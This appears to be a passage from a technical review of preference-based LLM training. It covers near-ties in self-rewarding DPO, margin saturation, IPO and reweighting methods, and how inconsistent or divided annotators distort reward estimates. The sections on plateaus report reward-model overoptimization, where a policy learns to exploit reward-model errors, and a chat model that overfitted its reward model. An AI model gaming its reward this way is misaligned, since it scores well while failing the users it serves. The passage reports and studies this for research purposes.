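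where $C$ is a constant that depends on the pair. The right side goes to zero as the representations converge, and so must the left. The coefficient never exceeds $\beta$, so the whole step vanishes. A weaker step leaves the next pair no easier to tell apart, and Wang and colleagues describe the result as a vicious cycle.

Wang and colleagues checked the first part of this argument on Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds of self-rewarding training, the representations of the two responses became more similar, and the difference between their scores shrank by a factor of nine. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, gave these scores, so a change in how the policy judges responses cannot explain the decline. They attribute the convergence to the loss of variety that other researchers have found after reinforcement learning.

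The last part of the argument is less secure because the proof treats a response as a point that can move smoothly through space, while text consists of separate tokens. Two paraphrases may have nearly identical representations but hardly a phrase in common, and such a pair can still produce a large step. The signal may also have weakened during the experiment, but training did not collapse. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7 percent at the start to 13.3, 17.0, 17.5 and 19.9 percent after the four rounds, and it was still improving when the experiment ended.

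Their remedy takes the two responses from different stages of training. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best response becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one, and it can come from either model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
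4. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred response, it takes its place.
5. DPO on the revised pairs turns the current model into the next one.

Each round of Wang and colleagues' method requires two training runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 27.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.9 for ordinary self-rewarding. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 34.0 and 21.5. The advantage was much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B (38.7 against 35.6) and almost absent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

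A wide contrast between preferred and rejected responses does not guarantee good results. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that always used the dataset's stored answer as the preferred response and the current model's lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Its best length-adjusted win rate was 9.8 percent, barely above the starting point. The stored answers could not improve with the model, whereas self-rewarding keeps producing better preferred responses. Using the initial model's responses as the rejected ones has a similar weakness, because they increasingly show mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

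### The argument that the training signal is too strong

*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same observation but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares UltraFeedback pairs, which other models wrote, with pairs that Mistral-7B wrote itself. The two responses in a pair had an average similarity of 0.64 in UltraFeedback and 0.86 in the self-written pairs, where 1 means the same meaning. Mistral also gave its own responses much higher probabilities than the UltraFeedback responses. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses differed by about 100 on average in UltraFeedback and by 2.6 in the self-written pairs.

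Shen and colleagues hypothesize that when DPO forces a model to separate two similar responses to which it already assigns high probability, the gradient becomes larger than the label justifies, making responses longer and less informative. The trained model's average answer did grow, from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, when they replaced the UltraFeedback responses with self-written ones and kept the same prompts and automatic judge.

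The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "too large" means too large relative to the evidence. The step may be small, as Wang and colleagues argue, and still be larger than a near-tie justifies. At the start of each round, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a coefficient of $0.5\beta$. A near-tie that the judge decided almost at random therefore gets the same coefficient as a clear preference. If the judge slightly prefers longer answers, that bias will add up over many near-ties. This would explain why responses grow longer when their quality is nearly equal, but confirming it would take an experiment with an unbiased judge.

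The *AIPO* method changes how much each pair counts. Write $s_\theta$ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference policy. The DPO margin is then $\beta(s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}})$, and the new loss adds a number $\alpha > 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

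At the start of a round, $s_\theta$ equals $s_{\text{ref}}$, and the coefficient becomes $\beta\,\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}})$. The coefficient is $0.73\beta$ if $\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}}$ is 1, where the reference policy already favors the preferred response, and $0.27\beta$ if it is $-1$, where the reference policy favors the response the judge rejected. The full method adds a second term that keeps the probability of the preferred response from falling.

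On Llama 3 8B, AIPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.8 for SPPO, another iterative method, and its responses were slightly shorter. The two were almost equal on Arena-Hard, at 33.8 and 34.0. Part of the benefit may come from an implicit length penalty. Long responses usually have low probabilities, so the new loss tends to give more weight to pairs in which the shorter response won. The loss also gives less weight to pairs where the judge's preference differs from the policy's, including some where the judge is right.

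The same experiments give a reason not to avoid similar pairs altogether. The two responses in each self-written pair were far more alike than those in the UltraFeedback pairs, yet training on the self-written pairs raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 20.8 to 23.7 percent. The benefit of training the policy on its own responses outweighed any loss from the reduced contrast.

### Comparing separately trained policies

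Near-ties also occur when people compare recordings of a robot's movements. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) teach four-legged robots to walk in ways that a person prefers, and they trace near-ties to what they call policy bias. Each new policy is a small update of the previous one, so its movements resemble the old ones, and a person comparing the two often can't say which is closer to the ideal.

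DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and keeps all the earlier policies. It then asks a person to compare movements from the newest policy with movements from an older one. The person can also answer that neither is clearly better. DAPPER uses these answers to train a second model, the discriminator, to predict whether a person will be able to judge a given pair. It uses the discriminator's predictions to choose the older policy for the next comparison.

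The discriminator also affects what the robots learn, because each policy's reward is a weighted average of the learned human preference and the predicted ease of telling the policy apart from earlier ones. Ease of comparison received 60 percent of the weight in the experiments. Kadokawa and colleagues report that DAPPER needed fewer questions than earlier methods and was the only method that kept learning reliably as they made the preferences harder to discern.

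Training a large language model from scratch after each batch of labels is too expensive, but developers can compare responses from different checkpoints or model families. Meta drew each Llama 2 pair from two model variants, and Wang and colleagues' method takes a rejected response from the initial model. Copying the second half of DAPPER would be riskier, because a language model rewarded for being easy to tell apart could learn conspicuous habits that don't help the user.

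### True ties and missed differences

A judge may be unable to choose because the two responses are equally good, or because one is better in a way that the judge has missed. Leaving a true tie undecided does no harm, since the policy would do equally well with either response, but missing a real difference makes the feedback worse. Suppose two answers about a contract read equally well, but one gives the wrong notice period. A judge who doesn't check the contract will see a near-tie, and may even prefer the wrong answer because it sounds more confident.

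Preference labels alone can't show whether two responses are nearly equal in quality or differ in a way the judges missed. If the only difference is a flaw that no judge notices, the estimated reward gap is zero, as it would be for equally good responses. Llama 2's annotation scale put both cases in its lowest category, which covered responses that were "negligibly better" as well as annotators who were "unsure."

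A more capable judge can detect some of the differences that a model misses between its own responses. In their self-rewarding experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those from AutoJ, an independent judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results as self-scoring, but the 13-billion-parameter version clearly improved both the ordinary method and theirs. The stronger judge must have detected differences that the model had missed, though not all of these would have been in near-ties.

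Small differences can also add up. In *CharacterFlywheel*, annotators compared each new version of the chat model with the one before it, and before the public launch the new version won only 50.2 to 52.5 percent of the time. Establishing which version is better takes about 1,500 comparisons at a win rate of 52.5 percent and about 240,000 at 50.2 percent. Yet the model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4 percent for the third version to 46.2 percent for the seventh. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this is a gain of 0.36 over four steps, or about 0.09 per step, which corresponds to a win rate of 52 percent.

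According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO training. This makes sense because adding ties to ordinary DPO made translation and summarization worse in the paper's experiments. Variants of DPO that accept ties as labels avoided this harm. But discarding near-ties treats them all as true ties. A strong policy's remaining errors may be the kind that judges overlook, so discarding can remove pairs where a closer look would have shown which response was better. A rubric that scores accuracy separately can sometimes reveal the difference.

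### Plateaus with other causes

We would expect near-ties to make gains shrink from round to round, but gains also shrink where near-ties can't be the main cause. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on grade-school math problems with known answers. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, so every pair had a clear winner. Accuracy rose from 55.6 percent to 73.1, 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 percent over four rounds, gains of 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The researchers reused the same problems each round, and a problem that the model always solves yields no pair, so the model can run out of new things to learn from even though every label is reliable.

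Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern when they ran four rounds of reward modeling and PPO on a small policy of 410 million parameters. A much larger "gold" reward model, used in place of human judges, labeled responses to 1,000 prompts per round. For most variants of the procedure, gains diminished after three rounds. Human difficulty in telling responses apart did not cause this decline in gains, because the gold model scores every response and can order even very similar ones.

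Wolf and colleagues point instead to overoptimization, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. It decreased over the rounds but never disappeared. The results also depended heavily on the data used to train each reward model and the starting point for each policy. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far produced much higher gold scores than the alternatives. Some policies that continued from an earlier round never recovered from overoptimization in that round. Restarting from the initial model was safer but limited how far the policy could improve.

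A setback in *CharacterFlywheel* had the same cause. The reward model preferred the twelfth version to its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, which is far from a tie. When Meta tested that version on real users, the share who engaged hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model and now treat win rates above 65 percent as a warning.

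A better test of whether near-ties cause a plateau is to change only the pairs. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they ran their method without the future model. This left ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds, except that rejected responses could come from the initial model. After the last round, the length-adjusted win rate was 25.7 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for ordinary self-rewarding, which is good evidence that the lack of contrast had been limiting training. But the gains still shrank, from 6.6 points in the second round to 3.8 in the third and 1.0 in the fourth.

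## Saturated margins

A policy can also stop learning from a pair because it already ranks the two responses correctly by a wide margin. The DPO coefficient falls from $0.5\beta$ at a margin of 0 to about $0.007\beta$ at a margin of 5. If the direction of the update stayed the same, raising the margin from 5 to 6 would therefore take about 94 times as many steps as raising it from 0 to 1. Common optimizers enlarge small gradients, but they scale the whole batch together, so a saturated pair still contributes little to the update compared with unsaturated pairs in the same batch.

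Some of this is desirable, since a policy has little left to learn from a pair it reliably gets right. How early a pair drops out depends on $\beta$. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. When two responses differ by 0.5 on that measure, the pair has almost no influence if $\beta$ is 10 but still has some if $\beta$ is 5. The paper also cites results from an earlier method, β-DPO. On pairs with large gaps, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the win rate from 7 to 31 percent, but on pairs with small gaps it lowered the rate from 43 to 33 percent. Dropping easy pairs early may therefore help, although a larger $\beta$ also keeps a DPO policy closer to its reference, which could explain part of the difference.

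### Unanimous labels and infinite gaps

When all the labels for a pair agree, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin. The average step is proportional to the share of labels that favor a response minus the share the policy predicts at its current margin $m$. With unanimous labels, the first share is 1 and the second is below 1 at every finite margin, so each step widens the margin a little more.

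In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) credits this argument to Azar and colleagues and notes that the problem is most acute in small samples. If 90 percent of judges would prefer a response, five judges will all choose it 59 percent of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them is unanimous. Even 100 unanimous labels show only that the reward gap is at least about 3.5, at 95 percent confidence, and set no upper limit on it.

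In practice, the margin stays finite because training ends after a few passes through the data, and because pairs share parameters, so one pair's label can limit the margin on another. The final margin therefore depends partly on when the developer stops training, which has nothing to do with how good the responses are.

### A bounded target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives each pair a finite target. It replaces the logistic loss of DPO with a squared error:

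$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(m - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

The loss is zero when the margin is one half. Each update moves the margin toward that value, narrowing it if it is already larger. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin reaches one half when the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference policy.

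If judges label the same pair many times and a share $p$ of them prefer one response, IPO fits a margin of $p - \tfrac12$, while DPO fits $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

| Share of judges preferring one response | Margin fitted by DPO | Margin fitted by IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

The two methods identify nearly the same pairs as close, but IPO hardly distinguishes a 99 percent preference from a unanimous one. When each pair has only one label, IPO also sets the same target for a near-tie as for an obvious win.

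IPO prevents infinite margins, but that does not seem to be enough to produce a better model, and IPO has often performed worse than DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama 3 8B, IPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 38.3 percent and DPO reached 46.8 percent. With Mistral-7B, IPO was slightly ahead, at 24.0 percent to DPO's 22.5 percent.

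The bound also applies to only one round of training. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study repeated rounds of IPO in which each new policy becomes the next reference. Updating the reference resets every margin to zero, so pairs that the policy had already learned affect it again, and the gains add up from round to round. The researchers prove that if judges rank the responses consistently, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response.

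Keeping part of the original reference limits how large the gaps grow. If the reference's log-probabilities are 90 percent from the current policy and 10 percent from the original reference, and the mix of compared responses stays fixed, the gaps level off at ten times the size they had after one round. In simulations on 4,924 small preference tables, each built from human ratings of four responses, policies also became more concentrated as the reference followed the current policy more closely. The researchers did not train a language model, but their analysis of DPO gave similar results.

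### Adjusting the target or the weight of each pair

SimPO subtracts a fixed target from the margin inside the logistic function, so a pair has to be separated further before its coefficient becomes small. Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, gives each pair $i$ its own target $\gamma_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\gamma\text{-PO}} = -\log\sigma(m_i - \gamma_i)$$

At a margin of 3, raising the target from 0 to 1.5 increases the coefficient about fourfold. The method sets the targets by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(m_i-\gamma_i)$ plus a penalty for targets that differ a lot from one another. Lowering the target of a near-tie reduces the loss more than lowering the target of a wide pair. The method therefore gives wide pairs higher targets than near-ties, so wide pairs contribute to training for longer.

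Adding this to SimPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1 to 39.0 percent, but the unadjusted rate rose only from 33.3 to 34.3 percent. For Mistral-7B, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 20.7 to 22.9 percent, a gain only slightly larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

Rho's method, MADPO, is meant to do the reverse. It first trains a reward model, which estimates the gap $h$ between the preferred and the rejected response, and then multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight:

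$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MADPO}} = -\,w(h)\,\log\sigma(m), \qquad w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

The number $c$ is above 1 when the estimated gap is small and below 1 when it is large. If the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, the weight is 1, because the formula would otherwise produce very large steps.

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarize Reddit posts and had a language model judge the summaries. Against the untrained starting model, DPO had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 42 to 45 percent, depending on how randomly the model sampled its words. Reducing the weight of wide pairs raised this to 48 to 52 percent, while strengthening close pairs raised it to 80 to 83 percent. Combining the two beat strengthening close pairs alone only when the model always chose its most likely next word, with a net advantage of 5.2 points.

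The formula helps explain why the wide pairs mattered so little. When the reward model agrees with the label, the weight never falls below one half, however small $c$ is. The weight can change much more for close pairs. If the estimated gap is 1 and $c$ is 4, a label that agrees with the reward model has a weight of 1.34, and one that disagrees has a weight of 0.07. MADPO therefore nearly ignores a close pair's label when it disagrees with the reward model.

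MADPO and γ-PO have opposite aims, but γ-PO reduces the influence of all near-ties, and MADPO mainly reduces that of near-ties with doubtful labels. Both may therefore work partly by filtering out noise. If so, saturation would be a smaller part of the problem than the descriptions of these methods suggest. An experiment that removed the doubtful labels before adjusting the margins would help settle this.

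### Gating the rejected response

The margin can widen even as the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and since training began the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 10 and that of the rejected response by 60. The margin is $0.1 \times (60 - 10) = 5$, so the pair is saturated, and DPO will do very little to restore the preferred response's probability.

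*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.9, making a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell even more, and probability shifted to the outputs that were already most likely. The paper attributes this to repeatedly lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already very unlikely.

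Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's term by a number between 0 and 1, the gate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - g\,\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(a(s-\tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ measures how likely the tokens of the rejected response currently are, $\tau$ is the level at which the gate is half closed, and $a$ sets how sharply it closes. The training step treats $g$ as a constant. A low gate weakens the push against the rejected response. It also shrinks the margin inside the loss, which keeps the coefficient larger. In the example above, a gate of 0.5 reduces the margin from 5 to 2 and raises the coefficient from $0.007\beta$ to $0.12\beta$.

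Gating delays saturation but does not prevent it, because the gate never closes completely and the margin still grows without limit as the rejected response becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the preferred response's probability unchanged, the rejected response's log-probability has to fall by 50 for the margin to reach 5 under DPO, and by 100 with a gate of 0.5.

Mouiche and Bahi measured the delay on held-out pairs, using four models and two datasets. With Pythia-410M on Anthropic's data, the average coefficient fell by 43.5 percent under DPO and by 24.8 percent with a gate based on the average token probability. Gating slowed the decline in seven of the eight model-dataset combinations. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the coefficient fell by only 5.0 percent under DPO but by 14.3 percent with a gate based on the least likely tokens.

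These figures also show that saturation was limited in many of the runs. On Anthropic's data, the average coefficient under ordinary DPO fell by 16.2 percent for Qwen1.5-7B and only 3.7 percent for LLaMA-7B. Held-out pairs may understate the problem, because margins are usually wider on training pairs. Even so, developers should measure saturation before trying to correct it.

With gating, the log-probability of the preferred responses rose by 1.2 in Pythia-410M instead of falling by 11.9. The evidence that gating produces better answers is weaker. The gated models won all 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, with win rates from 52.0 to 68.7 percent, but the test used only 30 prompts. The comparisons shared those prompts and many of the same models, so their results are far from independent.

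### Reward range and the number of samples

One-sided comparisons also make it hard to learn which of two strong responses is better. Suppose response A is better than a weak response C by 5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and response B is better than C by 7. Judges will prefer A to C 99.3 percent of the time and B to C 99.9 percent of the time. Telling A and B apart from these results takes about 870 comparisons of each with C, or about 130,000 if both gaps are 5 points larger. Comparing A with B directly takes a handful of comparisons in either case.

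*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces a weakness in earlier theory to this effect. Earlier guarantees for collecting comparisons during training required a number of samples that grew exponentially with the reward range $R$, the largest possible difference in reward between two responses. Their proofs bounded the error in predicted choices, then divided by the slope of the logistic function to bound the error in reward. That slope is roughly $e^{-R}$ at the widest gap. $R$ can be very large for a question with one correct answer, because judges almost always prefer the correct answer to a wrong one.

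Their algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids the exponential growth by gradually strengthening the opponent:

1. It fixes one policy as the sampler, starting with the reference policy.
2. The policy in training writes one response to each prompt, the sampler writes the other, and a judge chooses between them.
3. The algorithm updates the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus that encourages it to try responses that might beat the sampler's.
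4. After many such updates, the resulting policy becomes the new sampler, and the process repeats about $R$ times.

Even a weak sampler is useful at first. If the best response would beat it almost every time, the algorithm can find a policy that beats it well over half the time, which means an improvement of at least a fixed amount in reward. After about $R$ such improvements, the sampler is close to the best policy. The researchers prove that if a response $y$ is at most 1 point better than the sampler's response $y'$, then

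$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20R\,\big[P(y^* \text{ beats } y') - P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]$$

where $y^*$ is the best response. A small error in predicted choices now implies an error in reward that grows only in proportion to $R$. The total number of samples is at most about $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features that determine preferences and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in reward.

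The guarantee mainly describes how the requirement grows. At a range of 10, $R^7$ is 10 million, far too large for a labeling budget. The proof also assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the algorithm can represent the true reward function.

The researchers ran three rounds of a simplified version, without part of the bonus, on Llama 3 8B. This version reached a length-adjusted win rate of 40.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO, an earlier method with an exploration bonus, and 36.1 for iterative DPO. When the reward model from training judged responses to new prompts of the same kind, the three methods were within one percentage point of each other. These tests did not vary the reward range, so they do not show whether the exponential growth matters in practice.

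A further experiment with iterative DPO varied which model wrote one of the two responses in each pair. When the current policy wrote both, the trained model beat the initial model 91.2 percent of the time after three rounds. When the initial model wrote one of them, the win rate was 89.4 percent, and the rewards of the trained model's responses hardly changed between the second and third rounds. Wang and colleagues had more success using rejected responses from the initial model, but their method did not require every pair to include one.

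### Narrowing the gap between rounds

Developers can also make the rejected responses better as the policy improves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, do this without a judge. They ask the model for a response that deserves 10 out of 10, then for one that deserves a lower score, and use the first as the preferred response and the second as the rejected one. The lower score is 3 in the first round and 5 in the second. The paper gives the third-round score as 9 in one place and 7 in others.

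The researchers compared the schedule on Mistral-7B with a version that kept the lower score at 3. The first round was the same for both, with a length-adjusted win rate of 23.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Over the next two rounds, the rate rose to 24.2 and then 25.9 percent with the narrowing gap, compared with 22.8 and then 23.7 percent with the fixed gap. The result supports the idea that easy pairs become less useful, although a difference of 2.2 points on one model is modest evidence.

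The schedule is almost the opposite of Wang and colleagues' attempt to widen the contrast, but Xu and colleagues label each pair by the scores requested in the instructions, so the labels don't become random when a judge can't tell the responses apart. A label is still wrong whenever the model writes a better answer when asked for a 7 than when asked for a 10, which probably happens more often as the two requested scores converge. According to a separate reward model, higher requested scores produced better responses on average, but individual pairs can still be in the wrong order.

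### The limits of reweighting and replacing pairs

All these methods still learn from choices between two responses. If 100 judges unanimously prefer one answer about a contract to another, IPO sets the margin to one half, and MADPO uses a gap that its reward model estimated from the same kind of labels. Gate-DPO relies on how likely the rejected text is, which is a poor measure of how bad it is. SE-POPO and the narrowing schedule can produce a more informative response to compare against, but each new label still only records which response was preferred. Basing the margin on how strongly people prefer a response requires asking them to rate that strength as well as choose.

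## Inconsistent annotators

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 60 of them choose A. A Bradley-Terry fit turns this vote into a reward gap of $\log(60/40) = 0.41$ in A's favor. This gap is correct if everyone finds A slightly better and sometimes errs at random. But the vote could also be 60 to 40 because most people overlooked a serious flaw in A, because two groups wanted different things, or because the answers depended on how the question was asked. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research going back to 2015 that traces disagreement to ambiguity and differing values as well as to error. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise in all these cases, but makes it more accurate only when the disagreement is random error.

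### Random error

Random error averages out across judges. If each judge independently picks the better response 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time with 5 judges, 85 percent with 25, and 98 percent with 101.

The simplest way to measure random error is to have the same person repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on pairs they had first rated "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on pairs rated "much better."

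Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of these answers don't express a preference at all. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had scored both. In 20 percent of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user said hello and the model offered to help. More labels would make the average score for that greeting steadier, but the average would still mean very little.

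Inconsistent answers can also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether leaving out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

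### Differences that judges miss

A judge can miss a real difference, such as the wrong notice period in the earlier contract example. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, treats each label as a measurement of what the judge noticed:

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \sigma(b + a\,\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap that the judge would see after checking everything relevant, $a$ measures how much attention the judge gives the difference, and $b$ is a bias toward one response caused by something unrelated to the reward, such as its position on the screen or its confident tone. Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort, but does not use the theory to prove it.

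If 55 percent of judges choose A, then $b + a\Delta$ is 0.2. The true gap could be 0.2, with judges noticing all of it, or 2, with judges noticing a tenth of it. The responses could also be equally good, with judges pulled toward A because it sounds more confident. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because for any proposed set of rewards, some set of pulls reproduces the votes exactly. Even without any pull, the votes show only which response in each pair is better, not by how much.

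Low attention also makes each label less informative. The Fisher information about $\Delta$ becomes $a^2p(1-p)$, where $a$ is the share of the difference the judge notices and $p$ is the probability of choosing A. Near a tie, a judge who notices a tenth of the difference therefore provides about a hundredth of the information. With a gap of 2, this judge needs about 385 comparisons to establish which response is better, instead of a few. Entropy sampling and other rules that favor predicted ties may select many of these pairs, even though their labels provide little information.

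When some strengths are harder to notice than others, preference data can produce the wrong ranking even if most annotators pick the better response in every pair. Suppose the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see that B is better than C and choose it 88 percent of the time. A's strengths are harder to notice, so A beats each of the others only 60 percent of the time. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by their overall share of wins. B wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent, so the fit ranks B first.

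Xing suggests recording how long judges take. In an existing experiment, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times carried some. These fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. In that task, however, a large difference was also easy to see. A judge who overlooks the wrong notice period may answer as quickly as one who sees an obvious winner. A more direct test is to point out the notice period and ask again.

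### Majorities and strength of preference

People can also notice the same facts and still disagree. Suppose response A gives only the result of a calculation, while response B shows every step. Experienced users, who make up 60 percent of the population, mildly prefer A, the shorter answer. The other 40 percent are beginners who can't follow A, and they strongly prefer B.

If everyone always picks their favorite, A gets 60 percent of the votes and the Bradley-Terry fit returns a gap of 0.41, however strongly the beginners feel. If people instead choose with the usual Bradley-Terry randomness, the strength of their preferences has some effect:

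| Experienced users prefer A by | Beginners prefer B by | Votes for A | Bradley-Terry fit | Average of people's reward gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 39% | B ahead by 0.44 | B ahead by 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 58% | A ahead by 0.31 | A ahead by 0.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 53% | A ahead by 0.12 | B ahead by 1.2 |

When experienced users prefer A by only 0.5, they still choose B often enough that it wins overall, and the fit correctly favors B. When they prefer A by 2, they choose it reliably enough to outvote the beginners. Tripling the strength of the beginners' preference then lowers A's share of the votes by only five percentage points, because people with a gap of 2 already pick their favorite 88 percent of the time. The fit now favors A, although B has the higher average reward. More votes of the same kind would not correct this, because they would only confirm A's 53 percent share.

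Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*. An abortion policy and a traffic policy could both have 60 percent approval, but opinions on abortion would probably cluster at the extremes. The researchers also tested how well answers from a few people predict the spread of opinion in a larger group, using 39 people's answers to questions about social attitudes. A trained model needed about 44 percent fewer people than simple averaging to predict equally well when answers were on a five-point scale, but it had almost no advantage when they were yes-or-no.

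*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when annotators have different preferences, DPO with enough data ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but a medium summary beats each of them 50.3 percent of the time, so DPO ranks it first.

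The ranking also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Shirali and colleagues estimated political groups' preferences from 1,519 survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 20 percent of the questions. Unlimited data would not remove this effect, and theorists have bounded how much it can reduce average reward.

Whether the average reward should decide is a question of values. Some would let the majority win, and others would give disadvantaged users more weight. Shirali and colleagues treat the average as the natural choice for a single policy but call the decision social and political. Averaging also assumes that a reward gap of 2 means the same for every person, which is debatable if some people simply answer more consistently than others.

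### Linking labels to people

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels can't determine which response has the higher average reward. Repeated labels from the same person provide some of the missing information. In the table's last row, 87 percent of people would give the same answer twice, compared with 50 percent if everyone shared the fitted gap of 0.12. Two labels per person would be enough to show that people's preferences differ, but not to measure the average reward gap.

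Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many labels are enough. They want to rank language models by average reward when preferences differ between users and tasks. If a user picks model A over model B with probability $p$ on some task, the user's reward gap is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

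The term $p^k$ is the chance that the user picks A $k$ times in a row, so $k$ repeated comparisons are enough to estimate the $k$th term without bias. With $d$ repeats, one can estimate the first $d$ terms for each user and average the results over many users. The missing terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. In the example with experienced users and beginners, eight repeats per person would still put A ahead, but nine would correctly put B ahead.

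Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed for each user and task grows with $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the smallest difference in average reward between two models. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate. Halving $\delta$ adds a roughly constant number of repeats. A simpler method, which estimates each user's gap within fixed limits and then averages, needs at least about $1/\delta^2$ repeats, so halving $\delta$ roughly quadruples that minimum. One of the better methods draws a random number of repeats for each user and gives more weight to the terms it rarely reaches. It needs a constant number of repeats on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one of their experiments, although a few users must answer many more times.

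These results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent and that preferences have a known maximum strength. People remember what they just chose, so nine answers in a row would contain less information than nine independent ones. The number of different users and tasks must still grow roughly as $1/\delta^2$.

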